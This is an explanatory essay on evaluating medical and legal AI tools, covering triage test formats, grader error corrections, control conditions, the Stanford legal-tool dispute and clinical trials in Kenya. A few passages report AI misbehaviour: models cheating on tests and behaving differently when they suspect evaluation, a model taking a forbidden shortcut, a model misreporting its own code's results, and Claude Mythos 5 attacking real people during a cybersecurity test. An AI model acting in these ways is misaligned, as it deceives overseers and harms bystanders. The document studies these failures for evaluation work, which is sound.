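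OpenAI objected to the study's format, which allowed one message to ChatGPT Health and one answer. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company's reasoning is that patients using ChatGPT Health can answer follow-up questions and add context over several messages.

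Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because their cases were complete and well organised, whereas real patients leave things out. They kept the fixed letters to score every answer the same way, and they acknowledge that an open-ended answer might have been more hedged. They did not try any other wording of the prompt.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of answer format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first experiment, they gave five models an asthma case of their own, 25 times each with lettered options and 25 times each with free-text answers. Three of the models chose the letter for emergency care 0, 4 and 6 times, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats. An early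 version of the paper concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures.

Their second experiment undermined that conclusion. They took Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 cases, rewrote them as a patient might write them, and tested six models on them in four formats. The rates below are for the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
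|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 20.8% |

This time free answers looked much worse, largely because of how they were scored. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two of the six models also judged the free answers, with instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they marked this answer as C. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free answers made the advice conditional on something the patient still had to find out.

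Fraile Navarro and colleagues now make the narrower claim that the measured rate depends heavily on the format. They accept that their design can't distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health. Without the added variations, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases.

OpenAI is right that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often its product misses emergencies. But a different format might just as easily produce worse results, and there is little evidence that conversation would prevent the misses. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on diagnosing simulated patients. Letting the models converse with the patients changed their accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, and accuracy fell markedly when the patients held biased beliefs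 about their illness. The cases came from a medical exam, so they are only indirect evidence about triage.

Some of Ramaswamy and colleagues' other findings are harder to blame on the format, because they compare answers in the same format. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. Both sets of prompts required a letter as the answer, but ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests. A misleading opinion from friends or family also made the advice more likely to change in borderline cases, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%.

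### What would settle it

Testing OpenAI's explanation would require running the same cases through ChatGPT Health itself in both formats, with the patient's answers to likely questions written in advance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this kind of scripted conversation the most important experiment missing from their own work and other people's. OpenAI's explanation would look right if the under-triage disappeared once the chatbot could ask questions, and wrong if patients with ketoacidosis still got advice to see a doctor in two days.

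The test would also need many more emergencies, particularly ones that develop gradually, and independent physicians would have to agree on the right answers beforehand. The physician who audited Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results thought the emergency department was one of several defensible answers for the asthma patient without test results. If that view is right, some of the recorded errors are disagreements between doctors.

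Scoring should reflect what would happen to a patient who followed the advice. Whether "Go today, and go to emergency if your ketones are high" is safe might depend on whether the patient has a ketone meter and a car. Good advice also helps only if patients follow it. In one study cited in the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of patients whom a tool had rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% across the reviewed studies, partly because the studies defined it differently. None of them reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools.

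### How few tests use real patient data

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and 19 of those were randomised trials. Another 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,704 used exam-style tasks.

An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues, which *Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarises, found that only 5% of 519 studies used real patient data. The rise from 5% to 23% may be partly real, but the two teams could also have counted different things. In the ophthalmology review the share was 24%, and a further 26% of studies didn't describe their data well enough to tell whether it came from real patients.

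Even these figures overstate prompt coverage. Hospital records are real patient data, but doctors write them after the examination, in medical vocabulary. This makes them good test inputs for a tool that summarises records but poor ones for a chatbot that patients will use at home.

### The case for testing narrowly

A supplier can reasonably argue that a narrow product receives narrow inputs, so testing a dermatology clinic's scribe on tax law, for example, wastes money. This argument works well when the software restricts its inputs. If a renewal form offers a list of 40 drugs and a box for the dose, the supplier can test all 40 drugs, and users can't phrase a request in an unusual way.

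It works less well with free text, which can vary widely even on a narrow subject. Gökmen and colleagues tested one model on just two joints, and the rate of missed urgency still ranged from 12.5% to 41.7%, depending on whom the model was told to answer. They also wrote 20 pairs of cases that differed in one fact, such as a fever or a history of cancer. In 6 pairs the advice did not change as it should have, usually because the model did not treat the case as more urgent when the new fact required it.

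The defence also assumes that users know which inputs are in scope. One reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study argued that people in a true emergency would call an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. Many people having an obvious stroke would, but the study's patient with early ketoacidosis was thirsty, urinating a lot and slightly sick. People often ask a health chatbot because they can't tell whether something is serious, and they will still ask even though OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment".

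A supplier that relies on inputs being narrow should therefore state this as a claim in the safety case, for instance that at least 99% of messages belong to the types it tested. It can then check the claim against usage logs. A filter that blocks other requests may help make the claim true, if the filter works.

### Widening the coverage

Sampling real logs is the most direct way to find out what users type. A team draws messages at random, sorts them into types and uses the counts to estimate the shares in the formula, which are also the weights in a stratified test. Suppose 10 types appear exactly once in 500 messages. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides 10 by 500 to give a chance of about 2% that the next message is of a type not yet seen. The result depends on how finely the team sorts the messages, but it shows roughly how large the untested part is.

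A new product has no logs. The team can use logs from the service the product will replace, such as messages to a clinic's reception, or run the system alongside that service without showing anyone its answers. Either way, the messages were written to a receptionist, and people write differently to a chatbot. Patients also may not have agreed to this use of their messages. Logs don't contain the right answers, so clinicians still have to supply them.

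In systematic variation, the team takes one case and changes one thing at a time to produce inputs that a log may lack. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to test the effect of pressure, which is to ask each question plainly, keep the ones the model gets right, add one of seven kinds of pressure, and count how many answers change. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since eight dimensions with three settings each produce 6,561 versions of a single case. Software testers often cover only every pair of settings, which takes fewer than 20 versions but can miss a failure that occurs only when three settings are combined.

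Someone has to check that the variations change only what they are meant to change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a model rewrite the 60 cases in a patient's voice and told it to keep every fact. A physician still found that 8 of the rewrites had altered the content or the urgency, and the team replaced them. Variations also add little if they don't change the system's answers. The reviewer who had questioned the number of emergencies pointed out that race, sex and the other details barely affected ChatGPT Health's answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate stress tests.

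The third method is to write down which inputs the system may receive. Engineers of self-driving cars call this an operational design domain, and it might limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. The practice's top claim already sets some limits, and the description could add others, such as a maximum recording length of 20 minutes. Each limit needs a test and a way to detect breaches. Software can measure the length of a recording and perhaps count the voices, but only the doctor will notice when a patient is describing her husband's symptoms.

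The description should also name the versions of the model and the system prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgent it is. Compared with only asking for a letter, this raised GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 81.7% to 66.7%. They ran the new instruction only once per case, so the smaller change could be noise, but the 15-point fall is less likely to be.

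## When the comparison inside a test fails

Suppose the practice tests its scribe on 1,000 consultations much like its own, and an automatic checker flags no errors. This could mean that the scribe is excellent, or that the checker cannot recognise an invented drug allergy. To find out which, the practice needs a control condition, a part of the test in which it already knows what should happen.

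### What each control protects

For a positive control, the practice takes 100 notes that clinicians have confirmed as correct, plants one false fact in each, and runs them through the checker. If the checker catches only 30, its clean result on the 1,000 real notes is very weak evidence that those notes are accurate. The practice could still report any errors the checker found in real notes as a minimum count, once a person had confirmed them.

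AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, took this approach when it counted how often models cheat on tests. It checked its automatic monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, estimated how much the monitor missed, and described its counts as lower bounds. AISI also reports that an accidental setup fault made one cybersecurity test impossible to solve. Failing such a test is no evidence that a model lacks the skill, so an inability claim can't rest on it. Running a known solution first would expose the fault.

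A negative control gives the checker the confirmed-correct notes unchanged, and the checker should pass them. If it flags many of them, its false alarms are inflating the scribe's measured error rate. A measured rate below the pass mark still counts as a pass, provided the checker also catches real errors, because correcting for the false alarms would only lower the rate.

Comparing a tool with a baseline, such as doctors' own notes, an older model or work without the tool, is invalid if the two were graded by different people or covered different patients. The practice can then no longer claim that the tool compares well with the baseline, but it can keep any claim about the tool's performance on its own.

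The last control, a manipulation check, confirms that a deliberate change took effect. Suppose the practice sets up a speaker to play the sound of a crying baby while it replays consultations, and finds no extra errors. If the speaker was unplugged, the experiment provides no evidence about noise, although the notes can still be used as results from a quiet room.

### What an imperfect grader does to a low error rate

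Many teams save time by having a language model grade the output. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 notes contain a major fabrication, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Notes | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| With a major invention | 100 | 80 |
| Without one | 9,900 | 198 |
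| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

The measured rate is about 2.8%, so the scribe appears to exceed the practice's limit of 2 per 100, although its true rate is half that. Only 80 of the 278 flags, or about 29%, are real errors. The grader rarely flags a correct note, but most of its flags are still false because there are 99 times as many correct notes as faulty ones. Even a scribe that never invented anything would have a measured rate of 2%.

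If the practice knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. The team has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that people have already graded. The paper therefore adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, and a way of choosing calibration examples that makes the interval shorter.

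The correction works badly when the calibration set is small. Suppose the practice tried the grader on 200 correct notes and the grader flagged 4 of them. The measured false-alarm rate is 2% (a specificity of 98%), but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected error rate could then be from zero to nearly 3%, so the practice still wouldn't know whether the scribe meets the practice's limit.

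Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 correct notes. A practice that had checked 3,000 notes by hand could ignore the grader, because those notes would give the scribe's error rate directly and more precisely. A supplier might still find the calibration worthwhile, since it can reuse the result as long as the notes stay similar.

The correction also fails when the grader is poor. The correction's divisor is the share of faulty notes the grader flags minus the share of correct notes it flags. When the two shares are nearly equal, the divisor is close to zero, and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this problem with simulations and a set of exam questions. In the biology results, diagnostic checks could show that a comparison was unreliable but could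 not make it reliable. The correction applies only to yes-or-no grades, although scores on a scale have similar biases.

The grader may also judge one product more accurately than another, which makes comparing them harder. Suppose two scribes both have a true error rate of 1%, but the second's writing style lowers the grader's specificity to 96%. The measured error rates would be 2.8% and 4.8%, and a buyer would wrongly prefer the first scribe.

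Often the best remedy is for people to check every note the grader flags. In the example, clinicians would review 278 notes instead of 10,000 and confirm 80 errors. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated total of 100 errors. This estimate no longer depends on the specificity, but it depends heavily on the sensitivity, which the practice measured on planted errors. If the grader catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the scribe's own errors, the true total is 200.

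Whoever reviews the flags has to check the original material. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes nearly dismissing a grader's flags as bugs because the account Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave of its own work seemed so honest. The grader turned out to be right, because the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported. A clinician who judges a flagged note only by how well it reads, without listening to the recording, could make the same mistake.

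### Graders on clinical text

A grader's measured sensitivity and specificity apply only to text similar to the text it was tested on. BN and colleagues describe their earlier 2025 experiment, in which general-purpose detectors of invented content failed on clinical summaries. Detectors they trained on summaries with controlled facts did generalize to real clinical errors. A hospital should therefore run its own positive control on clinical notes before relying on a general detector, even one that scores well elsewhere.

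A model's good safety record is no substitute for that control, because declining to answer and spotting a wrong dose are different skills. BN and colleagues cite research in which models trained to refuse many requests often failed to find factual errors in clinical documents.

Some common measures can't detect a known difference. BN and colleagues compared real and synthetic therapy sessions and found that the two sets differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress. Their readability scores were almost the same, at 89.2 and 88.1. Readability would therefore be useless for judging whether a chatbot follows the therapy properly.

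Model graders can agree well with experts. For VERA-MH, a 2026 safety test for mental health chatbots that BN and colleagues discuss, reported agreement was 0.77 among licensed clinicians and 0.81 between a model grader and the clinicians' consensus. A single clinician would probably also agree more closely with the consensus than with a colleague, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model grades better than a clinician. A fairer test would compare the model and each clinician with the consensus of the remaining clinicians. Neither figure measures how often the grader catches the rare answer that could get somebody killed, which is what a safety case needs most.

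BN and colleagues propose a test that would help measure it. They would plant false diagnostic criteria, wrong treatment steps and invented drug interactions in therapy dialogues, check these errors against official guidelines, and ask models to find them.

### The dispute over legal research tools

In 2024 an unsuitable comparison led to a public dispute about AI tools for lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested products that look up legal documents and use a language model to write answers from them. They registered 202 questions on 22 March 2024 and over the next month put them to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and, as a baseline, GPT-4. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

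In the first version of the study, released in May 2024, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI 18%. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics objected that the two products do different jobs. Lexis+ AI is for general legal research, whereas Ask Practical Law AI searches a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters' equivalent of Lexis+ AI was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The study quoted an executive's statement that retrieving documents cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he had made it about the Westlaw product.

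Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters says in *AI on Trial* that it recommended that product and provided access in the days before publication, but LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) says the company agreed to give access shortly after publication. In both accounts, this happened after the researchers had finished testing Ask Practical Law AI.

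Thomson Reuters rightly pointed out that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its guides, so many of the 62% of answers that the study classed as incomplete may have been the right response. But that design doesn't excuse how often the tool hallucinated when it did answer directly, which was more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

The researchers then put the same questions to the Westlaw product between 23 and 27 May. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!* (2024) covered the updated study on 30 May. Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 33%, while Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17%. With 202 questions, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

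The study's ranking of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters was unsound in the first version, before the researchers added Westlaw. But the finding that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about one question in six did not depend on which Thomson Reuters product they tested. LexisNexis replied that its tool delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. The researchers counted those answers as hallucinations and argue that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

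The repaired comparison is still imperfect. LexisNexis had released a new version in late April, so the study compares an old Lexis+ AI with a newer Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis's 219, which gave them more chances to include a false statement. Among complete answers, about 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis's contained a hallucination. If Lexis's answers had been as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word had stayed the same, its figure would have been about 31%. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

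The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the legal products hallucinate less than GPT-4, but they gave GPT-4 no documents and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The instruction was meant to make its answers comparable, but it may also have made GPT-4 less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. To isolate the benefit of retrieving documents, they would have needed to run the same model with and without them, under the same instructions.

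Thomson Reuters responded with a much higher figure, putting the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90% in its internal tests (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). The company said it uses the kinds of questions its customers ask, and considers how helpful an answer is overall and how much harm an inaccuracy could do (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters*, 2024). Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, added that many customers had compared products side by side and chosen Westlaw.

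Both accuracy figures could be correct, because the questions and the marking differed. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say they were not estimating how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. They wanted to know whether document retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, and their results are strong evidence that it hadn't. The 90% figure is harder to assess, because an outsider would need the questions and marking rules. Customers' preferences are poor evidence of accuracy, since finding these errors often means reading the cited cases closely.

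*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a later evaluation by Thomson Reuters of another of its products, CoCounsel Legal. Experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. The product, tasks and marking all differ from those in the Stanford study, so the new evaluation can't show whether the 33% has fallen. By the rule of three, even 50 perfect results would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. The companies have also had more than two years to improve their tools, so the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how those tools perform today.

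### When the model suspects a test

Every test of a language model relies on the model behaving in use as it did in the test. If a model detects that a medical consultation is a mock one and performs better in it, the test will overstate how well it will perform with real patients. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

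A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, and if it does, the change may not make it look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

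A smaller experiment by peralice found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because mentioning "agent behaviour" hints at the purpose of the test.

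A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on its good behaviour than on its bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

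These studies are about models that act on computers, and a scribe that only drafts notes has fewer ways to behave differently. The practice can still easily check for a difference by running the same recordings with and without a line stating that the notes are part of an accuracy test, then comparing the error rates. A better check is to have the same clinicians mark a sample of notes from live use and compare the error rate with the one from the test. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between its safety tests and real use.

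### Repairing or reporting a failed control

A supplier might reasonably say that controls often fail, and that a failed control needn't invalidate a safety case if the team repairs it or reports it openly. The Stanford researchers' repair was credible largely because they had fixed their questions before seeing any of Westlaw's answers. AISI's cheating counts are useful even though its monitor misses some cases, because readers know the real numbers may be higher.

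Repairing a test can also hide a bad result. Suppose an unsafe scribe has a 5% chance of passing any one version of a test. If the supplier tries ten versions, each with a newly adjusted grader, and the results are independent, the scribe has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A hospital that sees only the successful version can't distinguish this from a pass on the first try. After changing a grader, the team should test it on new examples and regrade every output, including those that had passed.

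A safety case should therefore list every control the team ran, including those that failed, and state which decisions the team made before seeing the results. The practice's list might look like this, with imaginary figures.

| Control | Requirement set in advance | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 notes with a planted invention | Grader flags at least 75% | Passed: flagged 160 (80%) | Used the 80% to estimate missed errors |
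| 200 notes confirmed as correct | Grader flags at most 1% | Failed: flagged 4 (2%) | Clinicians checked every flag |
| Doctors' own notes | 200 notes, marked by the same checkers | Failed: only 60 patients consented | Dropped the claim to be "no worse than doctors" |
| 50 consultations replayed with noise | Noise audible on every recording | Failed: missing from 20 | Recorded those 20 again |

Three of these four controls failed, but the case is still usable because a reader can see how each failure weakened it. The practice should also have written down in advance how it would respond to a failed control. Otherwise it might check the flags by hand only when the automatic result was unfavourable. The plan should specify the definition of an error, the rules for excluding a note, and the version and prompt of the grader.

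Disclosing a failure is much less useful without an estimate of its effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Readers therefore know that the comparison with real use is doubtful but can't tell which way to adjust the results.

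Outsiders can fix a supplier's comparison only if they can use the product. Magesh and colleagues had to enter every question by hand through the companies' websites, and they report that newer legal AI companies restrict access more tightly. Before signing a contract, a hospital or law firm has more leverage than a researcher and can insist on the right to run its own controls.

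## Whether human review and other safeguards work in practice

Even a well-controlled test of a scribe's drafts does not show whether doctors correct at least 80% of major inventions before filing, as the imaginary practice's claim 2b states. Many safety cases for narrow uses of language models depend on a similar claim.

### From a faulty output to a harmed patient

For an error to harm a patient, the model has to make it, a person has to accept it, the accepted error has to change the patient's care, and the change has to cause an injury. The expected number of injured patients is

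H = N × e × a × d × h

Here N is the number of outputs and e is the share with a serious error. Of those errors, a is the share that reviewers accept. Of the accepted errors, d is the share that change someone's care, and h is the share of those changes that cause an injury.

Suppose the practice files 50,000 notes a year, 2% of drafts contain a major invention, doctors miss 20% of these, 10% of the missed ones affect care, and 5% of those injure the patient. Then one patient a year is injured. If doctors miss 60% instead, three are injured. Testing the drafts alone would not reveal this difference, so each rate needs to be measured separately.

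| Link | What the practice could measure |
|---|---|
| The draft contains a serious error | Errors per 100 drafts, checked against the recordings |
| The doctor accepts it | Share of known errors still in the note after review |
| The error changes care | Prescriptions, tests and referrals that relied on the false entry |
| The change injures the patient | Injuries per 1,000 patients, compared with patients seen without the scribe |

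*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a similar chain that starts earlier, with faults in the data and design. Each stage has its own indicators, a responsible person and a point at which someone must act. The indicators for the review stage include how often users follow wrong advice and how long they spend checking. The paper presents these controls as proposals to test, since there is little evidence that such governance reduces harm. It also points out that correct outputs can do damage, for instance when an accurate tool refers more patients than a clinic can see. The formula above leaves out that kind of harm.

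### What reviewers found in 16 Kenyan clinics

Researchers have measured several of these links at Penda Health, a private organisation that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. From early 2024, clinicians could press a button during a visit to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this tool.

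The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of them major safety concerns. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 visits, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. Harmful advice therefore reached the final record in 67 visits, which is 58% of the visits where it was given and 4.6% of all visits. Clinicians stopped it in the other 42%, so a safety case that relied on them to stop 80% would have greatly overestimated this safeguard for this tool.

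The tool also prevented some mistakes. The clinicians' original notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, most often about an inappropriate medicine. Changes prompted by the model reduced the risk in 118 of these, fully in 67 and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its results section gives the split.)

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than beneficial advice, calculating that they acted on 58% of the former and only 22% of the latter. However, a later audit of the major cases found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" that advice just by leaving the note unchanged, which they did in 62% of all visits. Inertia could therefore explain much of the difference. That explanation is not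 reassuring for a safety case, because reviewers are poorly placed to catch their own errors.

The harm ratings are also uncertain. Most records had only one reviewer, one person contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and many of the 37 were judgement calls. Penda's follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice. Clinicians adopted that advice in 67 visits, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the injury rate, assuming the follow-up would have found any injury.

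### What the Kenyan trial can and can't show

The next version of the tool commented automatically as clinicians typed, with a green, yellow or red signal. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

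Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group.

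Clinicians adopted harmful advice in nearly 1 visit in 20, yet patients did no worse. A trial that compares whole groups can't distinguish a tool that does nothing from one that hurts some patients and helps slightly more. Suppose the rates from the record review also applied in the trial, and that 1 in 10 of the relevant visits led to a treatment failure or prevented one. Harmful advice would then cause 4.6 extra failures per 1,000 patients, and corrected mistakes would prevent 8. The net effect of about 3.5 fewer failures would be well within the trial's range of 13 fewer to 1 more. Some harms, such as a missed cancer, would also rarely show up within 14 days.

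The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool did not cause a large increase in treatment failure in these clinics, but much weaker evidence about rare, severe harm. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, a result compatible with anything from 70% lower odds in the AI group to nearly double the odds. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which could affect the comparison because each group had only about 100 treatment failures.

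The paper's abstract states that the assistance "was safe", but its discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference as "evidence of safety equivalence". The warning is a better guide than the abstract for anyone citing the trial in a safety case.

The trial also does not show that clinicians were good at checking the model. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had raised a red alert. They considered its advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716. They rated the advice safe in 918 visits, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to safe advice. In most of those cases, the clinician presumably ignored the advice or followed only part of it. Clinicians who disregard much of what a tool suggests will block some of its errors without recognising them, but that protection disappears if they come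 to trust the tool.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this effect.

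Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the same problem with a language model that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

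In 48 cases the physicians were right and the model was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that pure automation bias would have made physicians give way nearly every time. These physicians were selective, but they were often misled by a citation that seemed relevant.

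The citations may not have caused the whole difference. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations generously. Still, suppliers often present source links as a safeguard, and this study is a good reason to test them on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

For a safety case, the study supports the comparative claim that physicians answer more accurately with the tool than without it. It counts against an absolute claim like 2b, although catching an invented fact in a note is a different task from answering an exam question. The conditions were also more favorable than a clinic's, because physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the model's. A doctor who reads a finished draft has no independent answer to compare it with.

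Working in a team doesn't necessarily help people catch a model's mistakes. In the pilot trial *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams that could consult a model during simulated emergencies often deferred to it and were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The trial was small and its participants were students, but it illustrates how one model can lead many people to the same mistake.

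### Why review may weaken as the model improves

If an AI scribe makes 2 major fabrications per 100 notes, a doctor who writes 150 notes a week will encounter about three a week. If the rate falls to 1 in 1,000, the doctor will encounter one roughly every seven weeks. Careful reading then almost never turns up anything, but at two minutes a note, checking 30 notes a day still takes an hour, which may be most of the time the scribe was supposed to save. Psychologists have also found that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

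Suppose the practice's doctors catch 90% of the scribe's major inventions at first, but only 60% once they are used to it. The figures below are for 50,000 notes a year.

| | Inventions in drafts | Caught | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scribe, 90% caught | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Same scribe after habituation, 60% caught | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Better scribe after habituation, 60% caught | 500 | 300 | 200 |

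The share of the scribe's inventions that doctors miss rises from 10% to 40%, so the practice files four times as many. If the supplier then halves the scribe's error rate, the practice still files twice as many as it did at the start. The error rate would have to fall by three quarters to make up for the weaker review.

If the practice counts only the doctors' corrections, it will see them fall from 900 a year to 300 and may wrongly conclude that the scribe has become three times as accurate.

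The 90% and 60% are hypothetical, and the real decline could be smaller or larger. Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they repeated, and responded less to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies. This evidence is indirect, since ignoring an alert is different from approving a faulty draft, though both could result from fading attention. Whether attention fades is also a question for anyone else who reviews a long run of similar outputs, including the physicians who check prescription renewals in Utah.

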